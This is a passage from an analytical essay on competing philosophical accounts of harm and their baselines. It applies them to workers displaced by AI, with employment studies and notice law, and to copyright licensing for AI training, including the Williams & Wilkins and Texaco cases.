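The past baseline gives the usual verdict in both stories. Phil is worse off than before Knight grabbed him, and Robin is no worse off for lacking clubs he never had. The baseline has trouble with the case Immerman calls Slow Decline, the patient from the first section whose treatment only slowed a disease. He draws his first lesson from this case, that a baseline should hold external factors constant. The disease is external because the treatment didn't cause it and it would have continued without treatment. If the treatment had given the patient a second illness, the baseline should leave that illness out.

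One can repair the past baseline by asking whether the event caused the person to be worse off than before. On this version, the treatment did no harm because it didn't cause the decline. Immerman tests this version with a case called Near Accident, in which a distracted driver is about to hit you and someone pushes you clear, so you fall and skin your knee. The push caused you to be worse off than you were a moment earlier, but it saved you from the car, and Immerman concludes that it was a benefit overall.

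That objection works only against an account of overall harm. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* describes a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. She may be better off for having scored, but the twisted ankle is still a pro tanto harm, and someone could say the same of the skinned knee.

A variation on Hanna's stolen medicine case is harder to answer. Suppose the patient's illness is chronic and stable, and the thief steals a cure. The patient is no worse off than before, so by the past baseline she has not been harmed, although the theft deprived her of a healthy life.

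### A neutral alternative

Immerman thinks the counterfactual comparative account goes wrong in the choking case because it compares the act with dismemberment, and an act can be much better than dismemberment and still be terrible. He also concludes that a baseline should replace the event with something neutral, and he suggests that, at a minimum, people who act neutrally towards you neither help nor harm you. He admits that this is circular, since it uses the idea of harm to set a requirement for an account of harm.

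Immerman thinks this circularity can be a real problem in a definition of harm. To find out whether the choking harmed Phil, we would have to compare it with a neutral act, and to identify a neutral act we would already have to know which acts harm people. But his lesson is only a condition that a definition should satisfy, and he thinks circularity is much less serious there. We can recognise that dismemberment harms people without having a definition, and so reject any baseline that relies on dismemberment. He compares his condition to a requirement some philosophers place on theories of knowledge: if someone knows one thing, and it entails another, then they know the other thing too. That requirement mentions knowledge but still rules out some theories.

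This defence works when people agree about whether the alternative is harmful. It helps less with the translator from the first section, whose client would otherwise have bought a rival AI system. Whether people accept the rival system as a neutral alternative depends on whether they think automating her work harms her, and the condition can't settle that question.

### Worse than duty requires

Some philosophers use moral obligations to define the neutral baseline. Under what Immerman calls the moral minimum account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been had the agent done only what morality required. Knight was obliged not to attack Phil, so the baseline is 100 and the choking is a harm of 60. Batman had no duty to give away the clubs, so he did no harm by keeping them, though he might have if he had promised to give them away.

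The moral minimum account also gives an attractive result in cases of neglect. Suppose a cruel man neglects his dog, which he would otherwise have beaten. The neglect is harmless on the counterfactual comparative account but harmful on the moral minimum account, whose baseline is the dog's condition with proper care.

A definition of harm in terms of duty can't also explain the duty not to harm. If Knight acted wrongly because he harmed Phil, and harmed Phil because he left Phil worse off than duty allowed, we still need to know why duty forbade the choking. Replying that there is a duty not to harm people is circular, because harm has already been defined in terms of duty.

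Such a theory would settle little in the golf clubs case. Suppose Batman's only relevant duty is not to harm Robin, and harm means leaving Robin worse off than if Batman had done his duty.

| Starting assumption | Baseline | Does keeping the clubs harm Robin? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batman must hand over the clubs | Robin has the clubs | Yes | Batman must hand them over |
| Batman may keep the clubs | Robin has no clubs | No | Batman may keep them |

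Whichever assumption we start from, we end up confirming it, as with protection and free use in Felix Cohen's trade-name example. A defender of a moralised baseline can justify the duties on other grounds, but then harm no longer explains them. To keep harm as the explanation, the defender must define it without mentioning duty, and may lose the attractive verdict on neglect. Immerman doesn't think this dilemma necessarily defeats the moral minimum account, because people want accounts of harm for several purposes, and only some require a definition free of morality.

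He thinks a case called Dog Attack is more damaging. A dog is about to attack a toddler, and the parent can stop it only by throwing a rock, which injures the dog. The parent had a duty to throw the rock, so the moral minimum is what the parent actually did, and under the account there is no harm, even though the rock plainly hurt the dog. Conversely, someone who promises to do something nice for their in-laws and does slightly less may fail in a duty while still benefiting them. The third lesson is that a baseline should keep harm and obligation independent.

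### Worse than nothing

Immerman defines neutrality descriptively. An act harms someone if and only if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them during that time. If Knight had done nothing to Phil, Phil's welfare would have been 100, so the choking was a harm of 60. If the parent had done nothing to the dog, it would not have been injured, so throwing the rock harmed it, although the parent was right to throw it. Batman does not harm Robin, because Robin is no worse off than if Batman had done nothing to him. The doctor and the person who pushes you away from the car do no harm either, because they leave people better off than if they had done nothing.

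On this account, neglect is a failure to benefit. Immerman accepts this because he thinks a failure to benefit can be very wrong, and much worse than a small harm such as stepping on a stranger's foot. An uncle who ignores his drowning niece does something terrible, even if drowning her himself would be worse.

Since the account doesn't mention duties, a moral theory could use it to explain a duty not to harm without arguing in a circle. This advantage depends on what "doing nothing" means. Merely breathing in a room uses up a little of everyone else's oxygen, so Immerman offers two readings without choosing between them: doing virtually nothing to a person, or neither harming nor benefiting them. The second reading would make the definition itself circular, and he grants that circularity in a definition can be a problem. The first avoids this but doesn't specify how much influence is too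 little to count.

It can also be unclear what doing nothing would have involved. Suppose Batman gives Robin the clubs and then takes them back. Immerman says that the two acts together do Robin no harm, but that the second act, considered alone, harms him.

The translator's case has a similar gap, because a client doing nothing to her could reasonably mean two things. The client might have left the old arrangement running, in which case she would have earned 50 and the AI system cost her 20. Or the client might have sent her no work and paid her nothing, in which case the 30 she now earns is a gain. Choosing the first baseline treats continued work from the client as normal, and that needs a defence, whether based on her reliance on the work or something else.

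The worse-than-nothing account's baseline leaves out only what the agent would have done next. It still includes other people's likely conduct, so pushing someone out of a car's path isn't a harm. In an example by the philosophers Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg, Phil asks Knight the way to the library, and Knight chokes him. If Knight had ignored him, Phil would have walked into the wrong building, where Knight's equally violent brother would have choked him. The account therefore implies that Knight did no harm. Johansson and Risberg find this implausible but not indefensible, since Phil was already heading for the brother. A later section examines a similar argument by AI developers, that a rival would have released the same model.

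Johansson and Risberg raise a stronger objection in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025). They describe people who do two things at once. Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. Alexandra kicks Brianna less hard while singing her a very nice song. Each would still have done one of these things without the other. The numbers below are illustrative and measure changes in the victim's welfare.

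| Act | Effect of the kick | Effect of the song | Actual total | Total without this act | Total if the agent had done nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's song | −50 | +10 | −40 | −50 | 0 |
| Alexandra's kick | −10 | +50 | +40 | +50 | 0 |

On Immerman's account, the song harmed Brian because he would have been better off if Alexander had done nothing to him. On the same account, the kick didn't harm Brianna because she would have been worse off if Alexandra had done nothing. The counterfactual comparative account, which removes only the act in question, gives the right answer in both cases. The moral minimum account also counts Alexander's song as harmful, because a man who met his obligations would not have kicked Brian.

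Johansson and Risberg consider several repairs, one of which compares the actual situation with a world in which the agent neither performs the act nor does anything in its place. On this account, Alexander's song did no harm if he would still have kicked Brian. But suppose Alexander wants to show off his multitasking and would do nothing to Brian unless he could do two things at once. Then he would not have kicked Brian without the song or a substitute, so the repaired account again implies that the song did harm.

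Under another repair, an act is harmful if doing only that act would have been worse than doing nothing. This fails when someone injects two chemicals that cause great pleasure together but agony separately, because each injection would count as harmful.

A more modest version applies the test only to the agent's total effect on a person. Johansson and Risberg find this much less interesting because it doesn't identify which acts are harmful. The total may be enough for some practical disputes, but it won't help a court decide which of a defendant's acts to prohibit.

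### Letting the conversation choose

Norcross himself responds to the choking case by denying that any single baseline is correct. On his contextualist account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than the "appropriate alternative" would have, and the conversation helps determine which alternative that is. He imagines that his father's will leaves him half of an estate that he would have inherited in full without a will. People discussing his plans to invest the whole estate can truly say that the will harmed him. If they are instead discussing how badly he treated his father, the appropriate alternative may be leaving him nothing, in which case they can truly say that the will benefited him.

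Immerman objects that this doesn't solve the original problem. Anyone who hears the story is told that Knight would otherwise have dismembered Phil, so that alternative is prominent in the conversation, yet the choking still seems harmful. If Norcross says that dismemberment isn't an appropriate alternative, he has to explain why. Immerman also doubts that harm can be important in ethics if it varies with the conversation, because what people ought to do doesn't vary that way.

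Norcross and Eggleston disagree about which alternative an act should be compared with to decide whether it harms someone. In their example, a scientist's machine will cause a victim agony unless someone presses one of a hundred buttons. Button 99 reduces the pain very slightly, each lower number reduces it further, and button 0 prevents it entirely. A visitor presses 99. Norcross says that this harms the victim. Eggleston calls the choice monstrous but says it benefits the victim very slightly, because the victim would have suffered more if the visitor had done nothing or been absent.

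Eggleston then adds buttons that would make the pain worse than if nobody pressed anything. Pressing 99 now looks even less like a harm. Eggleston argues that if the extra buttons change the contextualists' verdict, their account is too sensitive to options nobody chose.

Norcross answers, in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), that people in almost any conversation would still treat button 0 as the appropriate alternative, because they don't accept suffering so easy to prevent. He also points out that Eggleston's two baselines can conflict. Suppose a bystander would have pressed 0 if the visitor had been absent. Pressing 99 was then a serious harm compared with the visitor's absence, but still a benefit compared with the visitor's inactivity.

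Norcross says openly that moral concerns help pick the alternative. It would therefore be circular for him to argue that pressing 99 was wrong because it was harmful, but he doesn't argue this. In his view, once we know the result of each button and that 0 was as easy to press as 99, we know everything about the morality of the choice, and the word "harm" adds nothing fundamental.

Contrastivists, such as Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, go further and treat judgements of harm as comparisons with stated alternatives. Choking Phil was harmful compared with leaving him alone and beneficial compared with dismembering him. Immerman objects that on this view a gift of $100 is a harm compared with a gift of $200. This result is tolerable if speakers always name their comparison, but they would still have to argue about which comparison matters for blame or compensation.

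### Sorting the options

In *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, Thieme looks for a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's next choice or on the conversation. Thieme divides the outcomes open to the agent into two groups. The better group contains the outcomes worth wanting for the person affected, meaning those that are more similar to the best outcome than to the worst in how that person fares. The worse group contains the rest. An act is harmful overall if it guarantees an outcome in the worse group.

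For Phil, 40 is closer to 10 than to 100, so choking and dismemberment both go in the worse group, and either attack is harmful. This develops Feldman's idea that the attack matters more than its exact form, but it also lets Thieme say that the choking itself was harmful.

Thieme accepts that similarity is vague, since it depends on how a life goes over time as well as on its total welfare. Mild injuries pose a more serious difficulty. Suppose Knight could leave Phil alone, slap him or kill him, giving Phil a welfare of 100, 95 or 0. The slap is grouped with leaving him alone, so Thieme's rule counts it as a benefit. The golf clubs also remain a problem, because if Batman can only give them or keep them, keeping them is the worse outcome and therefore a harm.

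Alexandra's kick is another awkward case. If she could have only kicked, only sung, done both or done neither, the outcomes for Brianna would have been −10, 50, 40 and 0 respectively. The outcomes of 50 and 40 form the better group. Kicking could lead to −10 in the worse group or 40 in the better one, so the rule implies that the kick did no overall harm.

### When no fact settles what would have happened

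Counterfactual baselines assume that there is a fact about how a person would otherwise have fared. Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, describe a driver who plans to toss a coin at the next junction. If she turns right, she will probably find treasure, and the rest of her life will be worth 5. If she turns left, a gang will probably enslave her, and it will be worth −5. She dies before she reaches the junction. Nothing settles how the coin would have landed, so her death may count as anything from a loss of 5 to an escape from −5, a result Pitcovski and Peet find acceptable.

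The problem becomes much more general on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, where the laws of nature fix only the probabilities of events. The closest worlds then include a few in which something bizarre happens. Suppose a woman dies at 20. In some of the closest worlds where she lives on, the rest of her life is worth 2, 4 or 6. In another, it is worth −10 because a freak quantum event damages her brain and leaves her in constant agony. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, it is then indeterminate whether her death deprived her of a future worth as much as 6 or spared her one worth −10. The harm or benefit of almost any event would be indeterminate across a similarly wide range.

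An obvious remedy is to ignore the freak worlds. If the other three are equally likely, she lost 4 on average. But Pitcovski and Peet argue that such remedies fail when the actual world is the freak one. Suppose someone buys a lottery ticket for 1 and wins 100, against enormous odds. Buying the ticket benefited her by 99. But if she hadn't bought it, she would have lost in nearly all the closest worlds where she did, so not buying it would also have counted as a benefit. They suggest that abandoning the counterfactual comparative account may be the best option, but that no existing alternative explains harms of deprivation such as death.

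Adam Wingårdh thinks examples like the choking case have limited force because they are special cases. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Wingårdh argues that counterfactual accounts fail in most ordinary cases, because it is usually neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that the victim would not have been. The objection also applies to accounts in which we imagine the absence of a state of affairs the event caused, instead of the absence of the event itself.

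If Wingårdh is right, people who state confidently what would have happened are often choosing a baseline without noticing. They could still use an average or typical outcome to set compensation, but they would need a reason for that choice. Formal definitions of harm based on causal models, covered in a later section, make part of the choice explicit by requiring someone to specify the alternative action.

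### Harm without comparison, and ethics without harm

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin rejects comparative accounts. She holds that harms are conditions such as pain, injury and disability, which are bad for people whatever the alternative would have been. A crushed windpipe is such a condition, so on her view Knight harmed Phil. Shiffrin also objects that the counterfactual comparative account leaves out a moral difference: other things equal, the reasons against harming people seem stronger than the reasons for benefiting them.

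Non-comparative accounts have trouble with losses that don't leave anyone in a bad condition. A painless death may involve no suffering, and a translator whose income falls from 50 to 30 may still live comfortably. Unruh therefore counts as harm both a loss of well-being compared with before and a condition that is bad in itself. This covers more cases but still needs a standard for a bad condition. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg propose that harming people means negatively influencing their well-being. That fits the song and the kick, but people who disagree about Batman can disagree just as easily about whether he influenced Robin's well-being.

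Bradley concluded that the concept of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that moral theorists should stop using it. They can describe Phil's welfare under each of Knight's options, and say what Knight owed him, without calling anything a harm. Avoiding the word would keep arguments from switching between two of its senses. Eggleston, arguing against Norcross, points out that tort law and other practices depend on a definite answer to whether a particular act harmed a particular person. Under Bradley's proposal, the rules of such practices would have to be stated in other terms, but the same choices would remain. For example, a court awarding damages would still have to decide which alternative to compare with what happened.

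The table below applies the accounts to seven cases. It assumes that Batman made no promise but would have given Robin the clubs, that the neglected dog's condition declined, and that its owner would otherwise have beaten it. The contextualist row gives the verdicts likely in most conversations.

| Account | Choking | Golf clubs | Slow Decline | Near Accident | Neglect | Dog Attack | Alexander's song |
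|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common judgement | Harm | Disputed | No harm | No harm | Disputed | Harm | No harm |
| Counterfactual comparative | No harm | Harm | No harm | No harm | No harm | Harm | No harm |
| Worse than before | Harm | No harm | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Caused to be worse than before | Harm | No harm | No harm | Harm | Depends on whether neglect is a cause | Harm | No harm |
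| Moral minimum | Harm | No harm | No harm | No harm | Harm | No harm | Harm |
| Worse than nothing | Harm | No harm | No harm | No harm | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| Contextualist | Harm | Depends | No harm | No harm | Harm | Depends | No harm |
| Question-centred | Harm | Harm | No harm | No harm | Depends on whether neglect is closer to care or to beating | Harm | No harm |
| Non-comparative | Harm | No harm | No harm | Harm in one respect | Depends on whether neglect is a cause | Harm | No harm |

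## Workers displaced by AI

When an employer replaces a worker with an AI system, she usually suffers a setback, because she earns less than before and less than if the employer had kept her on. The setback harms her in Feinberg's stricter sense only if it also wrongs her, which depends on whether she was entitled to the work. The traditional answer in law and economics is that she wasn't, because losing out to lawful competition wrongs no one.

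### Why competition is usually not a wrong

Mill gave the best-known version of this answer in *On Liberty* (1859), the book that set out the harm principle. Whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from others' wasted effort and disappointment, but Mill thought it better for mankind that people pursue their aims anyway. He wrote that "society admits no right, either legal or moral, in the disappointed competitors" to be spared this suffering, and that society should step in only when someone wins by force, fraud or treachery.

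English judges had reached the same result centuries earlier. In the Gloucester Grammar School case (1410), two schoolmasters sued a rival whose new school had forced them to cut their fees from as much as 40 pence to 12 pence per child each quarter. They lost, and one judge compared them to a miller whose neighbour builds a second mill. Lawyers call such a loss *damnum absque injuria*, or loss without legal injury. But a competitor can still be liable for the methods he uses. In Keeble v Hickeringill (1707), Chief Justice Holt said that a schoolmaster could sue someone who frightened his pupils away with guns.

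Economists separate losses that pass through prices, which they call pecuniary externalities, from direct damage such as that caused by pollution. When the translator's income falls from 50 to 30, the client keeps the other 20 or shares it with the company that sells the AI system. If factory smoke ruins 20 worth of her furniture, nobody receives the 20. A tax on smoke can therefore raise total income. Charging the client for the translator's loss would mostly move money around and discourage a cheaper way of translating.

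All three versions assume that nobody is entitled to a place in the market. Under the legal maxim, the schoolmasters lost nothing they had a right to, but the maxim doesn't explain why they had no right. The economists' sum gives equal weight to the client's gain and the translator's loss, which is reasonable only if she had no claim to the old price. Theft also moves money from one person to another, but people don't think the thief's gain excuses it.

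Mill grants that people who lose out to competition suffer, but he defends competition because it serves the general interest. This avoids the circular argument that competition harms no one because nobody is entitled to customers, where the only reason given for denying the entitlement is that competition harms no one. Mill's argument is strong if AI makes translation much cheaper and translators soon find other work, and weaker if a few firms keep the savings and the translators stay unemployed.

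The economic argument has a similar weakness. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when people lack information or cannot insure against important risks, losses caused by price changes can make the economy less efficient as well as redistribute income. A translator can't easily buy insurance against her occupation becoming obsolete. That is a reason to consider public insurance without assuming that she had a right to her job.

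### Arguments for an entitlement

One argument for such a right is that people train for a career and build their lives around it. Steelworkers in Youngstown, Ohio, made this argument after U.S. Steel announced in 1979 that it would close two mills there. Managers had said the mills would stay open as long as they were profitable, and the workers had tried to make them so. At an early hearing, Judge Thomas Lambros suggested that the long relationship between the company and the town might have created a property right. He later ruled for the company, and in 1980 an appeals court agreed that the law recognised no such right. It also held that the mills had not met the profitability condition.

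Reliance alone is a weak ground for a claim, because whether it was reasonable to count on the work depends partly on whether one had a right to it. If translators count on their work only because they believe the law protects it, their reliance doesn't show that the law should. The case is stronger if the client encouraged the reliance, for instance by asking a translator to learn its technical vocabulary and promising her five years of work. Her claim then rests on the promise, which doesn't depend on a prior right to the work. A general duty to compensate anyone who trained for a job would also give people a reason to train for jobs that are about to disappear, much as Coase's farmer had a reason to plant crops where the cattle would trample them.

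A second argument is about fair shares. If AI saves clients and readers 30 and costs translators 20, the winners could pay the translators 20 and still be 10 better off. Mill accepted something close to this in the case of machinery. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he wrote that legislators could have no more legitimate concern than the workers "sacrificed to the gains of their fellow-citizens and of posterity". So for Mill, displaced workers have a claim on the legislature even though they have no right against the competitor.

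This argument offers an independent ground, because it rests only on the worker's loss of income and a principle about sharing the costs of a policy that benefits others. It doesn't imply that the employer did anything wrong. But it applies just as well to someone who lost a job to cheaper imports or a change in fashion, so it supports tax-funded insurance or retraining better than a special charge on AI companies.

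The third argument is about bargaining power. Hale's argument implies that what the translator would get under existing rules is not a neutral baseline. If translators had bargained together before the client bought the system, they might have secured part of the savings. Someone who uses this imagined bargain as the baseline has to explain what would make it fair. Calling it fair because it leaves the translators unharmed would be circular. The principle that people should have a say in decisions that reshape their working lives does not depend on a definition of harm, but it supports a right to negotiate rather than any particular share of the savings.

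### What a notice law protects

Existing laws give workers limited entitlements. The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988 requires most employers with at least 100 full-time employees to give 60 days' written notice of a mass layoff. A layoff usually counts if it affects at least 50 workers and at least a third of the workforce at a site. An employer that gives too little notice owes each worker pay and benefits for the missing days, unless an exception applies.

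A call centre with 300 full-time employees, each earning $200 per working day, adopts an AI system and dismisses 120 of them with 20 days' notice. The Act applies because 120 is 40% of the workforce. The notice is 40 days short. Most courts count only working days, so if 28 of the 40 are working days, each worker would be owed $5,600 in pay. An employee who is then out of work for a year loses $52,000 in earnings. If the company had given the full 60 days' notice, she would still lose the $52,000 but would be owed nothing under the Act. The same would be true if the company had dismissed only 90 people without closing any department, because 90 is less than a third of 300.

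The Act's baseline is therefore a worker who received proper notice, and it doesn't assume that anyone had a right to keep the job. This baseline can be justified independently of the Act, because the employer usually knows about the layoff first and can often share the information easily, and workers with two months' warning can look for another job while they are still earning. These reasons support some period of notice, though not 60 days in particular. Workers now plan around the 60 days, but they do so because of the Act, so their plans can't show that Congress was right to pass it.

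French law accepts technological change as a reason for redundancy but requires the employer to try retraining and redeployment first. British law entitles employees to redundancy pay after two years' service, and the amount rises with length of service. These rules protect people who already have jobs, but not people whom a firm would have hired if it had not adopted AI. Economists have found that much of the change in employment so far has been in hiring.

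### Comparison groups in the employment studies

To estimate how many jobs AI has eliminated, researchers need to know how many jobs would exist without it. Researchers can't observe that, so they compare workers whom AI probably affected with workers whom it probably affected less.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from the US payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups according to how far language models could do or assist with the work. They then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the others. Exposed employment is therefore 19% below where it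 would be if it had kept pace:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 / 1.10) ≈ 0.19

This doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. About 57% of workers in the age group were in exposed occupations in November 2022, so one can rescale the study's figures to a group of 1,000 young workers and try other baselines:

| Baseline | Jobs in the baseline | Jobs in June 2026 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
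| Exposed jobs, had they grown as fast as the others | 627 | 507 | 120 |
| Exposed jobs in November 2022 | 570 | 507 | 63 |
| All the age group's jobs in November 2022 | 1,000 | 980 | 20 |

The figure of 120 is right only if, without AI, exposed occupations would have grown as fast as the others. It is too high if some graduates who couldn't get exposed jobs took less exposed ones, because they added to the comparison group's growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between the groups, but a graduate who never got an exposed job wouldn't count as switching. The figure of 20 may be too low, because employment in every older age group grew over the same period, and young people's employment might have grown too without AI.

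Older workers provide a second comparison. Experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap, which counts against explanations that should affect everyone in an occupation. But the result is sensitive to education. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points, and it falls to 9 after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well brings it to 8, an estimate too imprecise to rule out zero. Education might be the real cause, or it might be part of how AI has its effect, since AI is good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. The groups had also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT, but were roughly back where they had been by late 2022. The economists describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused.

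They also found that the gap came from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, by at least as much as those in the least exposed occupations. Most of the missing workers are therefore people who were never hired, like Robin, who never got the golf clubs. They may be worse off than they would otherwise have been, but comparing them with their own past shows no loss, and it is generally impossible to say which applicants a firm would have hired.

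The pattern in France is similar. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), such hiring of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen since November 2022 by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. Yet total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

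The two findings are compatible because Bergeaud and colleagues also found that fewer contracts were ending. If a firm with 100 employees used to hire and lose 20 people a year and now hires and loses 15, it still has 100 employees, but it hires five fewer people each year. Comparing occupations can detect this change, but comparing total employment at firms can't. Comparing firms would also miss any jobs lost at firms that don't use AI, for instance because competitors that do use it took their customers.

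The French press described the result in two ways. The headline of Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* refers to 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for young people. The headline of Delacroix (2026), *L'IA vole 75 000 emplois par an aux jeunes diplômés*, says that AI steals 75,000 jobs a year from young graduates. Calling this stealing assumes that the jobs already belonged to the graduates. The second headline also treats contracts as jobs, but when fewer people leave their jobs, hiring can fall without an equal fall in the number of jobs.

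A Statistics Canada study, described in CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. For workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, and from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. The decline was half a percentage point smaller in the vulnerable jobs. Someone who used the less exposed group as the baseline, as the US study did, would have to conclude that AI had helped young workers in vulnerable jobs.

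A more likely explanation is that something else reduced hiring in the comparison group. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, mentions US tariffs, changes in immigration and rapid population growth. *The Weakest Link*, a September 2026 report on young workers in Canada, finds that vacancies fell especially sharply in entry-level jobs such as cashier and shelf stocker. If many of the less exposed jobs are like these, they are a poor guide to what would have happened in the exposed jobs without AI. The Canadian figures suggest that AI isn't the main reason for the general fall in youth hiring, but they don't show that it had no effect. The Bank of Canada, which looked at unemployment risk since 2019, found that people in highly exposed occupations had more trouble finding work than those in less exposed ones, though the two groups continued to leave or lose jobs at similar rates.

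The size of the fall also depends on the starting date. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9% in the Canadian study, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021. A study that started then would find a fall about five times as large. Mehdi thinks firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic.

Researchers can remove some of these influences by comparing workers within the same firm. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* describes a Swedish study that did this using records of the whole workforce up to June 2025. Among 22- to 25-year-olds with the same employer, employment in exposed occupations fell by 6.5% relative to less exposed ones. This comparison rules out a recession that hits all of a firm's young workers equally as the cause, but not one that hits its programmers harder than its cleaners.

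These studies do not show how many jobs have been lost to AI overall. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that it is too early to tell what AI's total effect on employment is, partly because few firms had adopted AI widely.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists effects on the labour market among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI and notes that economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for those that AI eliminates. The implied baseline is total employment and wages in an economy without the added automation. On that baseline, there is no loss if 100 translators lose their jobs and 100 electricians find work building data centres at the same pay, even though each translator is worse off. The baseline works for forecasting unemployment and doesn't assume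 that anyone had a right to a job, but it can't show which workers AI harmed or whether anyone owes them compensation.

### When a rival would have automated anyway

An employer may admit that a worker is worse off but say that a rival using AI would soon have taken the work anyway. This is a pre-emption defence, and it requires evidence of when the rival would have acted. Suppose a worker's annual income falls from 50 to 30 today, and competition would have forced the same cut two years later. The employer's decision costs her 20 a year for two years, or 40 in all, and the defence applies only to her losses after that.

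Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) followed 62 million US workers at 285,000 firms and used job advertisements to identify the firms that were introducing generative AI. Junior employment at those firms fell sharply relative to the other firms, mainly because of slower hiring. This gap would not have appeared if every firm had been cutting junior jobs at the same rate regardless of AI. But the other firms may be only a few years behind, and firms that choose to adopt AI may differ in other ways. Employers' own explanations aren't reliable evidence either, since DG Trésor notes that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons.

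Every firm in an industry can use the defence at the same time. If ten firms automate, and each would have lost its work to the other nine by holding back, each can truthfully say that its own decision made no difference. The loss appears when what happened is compared with a world in which none of the ten automated, because the workers would then have kept their jobs. That comparison could support an industry-wide levy if there is an independent reason to make the industry pay, such as fair shares, but it doesn't show that any single firm should have held back.

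The defence also fails against claims that don't depend on what a rival would have done. The call centre that gave 20 days' notice still owes its workers pay for the missing days, whatever its competitors were planning. A client that promised a translator five years of work can't break the contract on the grounds that another client would have replaced her. The argument from fair shares also holds, since the public gains from cheaper services whichever firm automates first. The defence works best against applicants the employer never hired, who have no contract or notice period to rely on.

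## Licence fees for training AI on copyrighted works

A novelist has a right to stop others from copying her books, whereas a displaced translator usually has no right to her client's business. In the United States, the main limit on the novelist's right is fair use, a defence that permits some copying without permission or payment. Judges decide whether a use is fair partly by considering how much it harms the copyright owner. The extent of the right therefore depends partly on the harm, but owners often measure that harm by assuming that the right already covers the use.

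The Copyright Act requires judges to weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copied work, with fiction better protected than factual writing; how much of the work the user took; and the effect of the use on the work's potential market or value. The purpose favours the user mainly when it is transformative, which the Supreme Court has described as adding something new, with a further purpose or different character. A parody of a song is the standard example.

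Licence fees create a circular baseline under the fourth fair use factor, which concerns the effect on the market for the work. The novelist in the Coase example would have received 6 for training rights if the AI firm had needed her consent. She has lost money she was owed only if training isn't fair use. A court that counts the 6 when deciding whether training is fair use has therefore already assumed that it isn't, while a court that ignores the 6 because nobody owes fees for fair uses has assumed that it is.

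Owners could make the same argument against any fair use. A critic who quotes two lines of a poem could have paid for them, so the poet can point to a missing fee. Lost sales are different because an author whose novel is pirated can compare her sales with what they would have been without piracy. That comparison also assumes a right to sell copies of the book, but nobody in these cases disputes that right.

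### Photocopies of journal articles

American judges first confronted the problem when Williams & Wilkins, a publisher of medical journals, sued the government because two federal medical libraries photocopied articles for researchers without paying. The publisher included the royalties it could have charged in its losses. In 1973 the Court of Claims ruled for the libraries by four votes to three. The majority refused to measure the loss by those royalties because doing so would assume that the publisher had a right to license the copying, which was the question in the case. The Supreme Court split evenly in 1975, which left the ruling standing without endorsing it.

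The majority looked instead at the publisher's subscriptions, which had grown while the libraries were copying. This uses the past as the baseline, which can miss harm to a publisher that is still growing. If a journal's subscriptions rose from 1,000 to 1,200 in a year but would have reached 1,300 without the photocopies, the journal lost 100 subscribers to copying even though its total grew. The majority's other reason, that stopping the copying would damage medical research, gave it more independent support.

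Publishers set up the Copyright Clearance Center in the late 1970s to sell companies licences to photocopy articles from many journals at once. In American Geophysical Union v. Texaco (1994), 83 publishers sued the oil company over copies its scientists kept in their own files. To keep the trial manageable, the parties focused on eight articles that one randomly chosen scientist had copied from a journal about catalysis. The Second Circuit Court of Appeals found little evidence that the publishers had lost subscriptions because of Texaco's copying, but it counted the lost licence fees as harm and ruled against Texaco.

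The majority accepted that if judges counted every unpaid licence fee, the fourth factor would always favour the owner. It therefore counted only fees from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed" markets. Photocopying licences qualified because companies were already buying them. The majority also thought it fairer to copy without paying when there is no easy way to pay. It noted that Congress had encouraged publishers to set up a clearing house.

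Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented. He considered the licensing scheme neither traditional nor reasonable, and he saw serious obstacles to its becoming a real market. He also thought the majority's reasoning was still circular. He wrote that "the market will not crystallize unless courts reject the fair use argument", yet under the fourth fair use factor judges needed a market before they could find that Texaco had harmed one.

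The majority's limit excludes fanciful markets but doesn't remove the circularity, because whether a market is likely to develop depends largely on what buyers think the law requires. If every company in 1994 had been certain that its scientists could copy articles freely, few would have bought licences. The point about Congress is better, because appealing to a legislature's wishes doesn't assume the verdict. But Congress was thinking about photocopiers, so we can learn nothing from its encouragement about training a language model.

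### Uses that owners can't charge for

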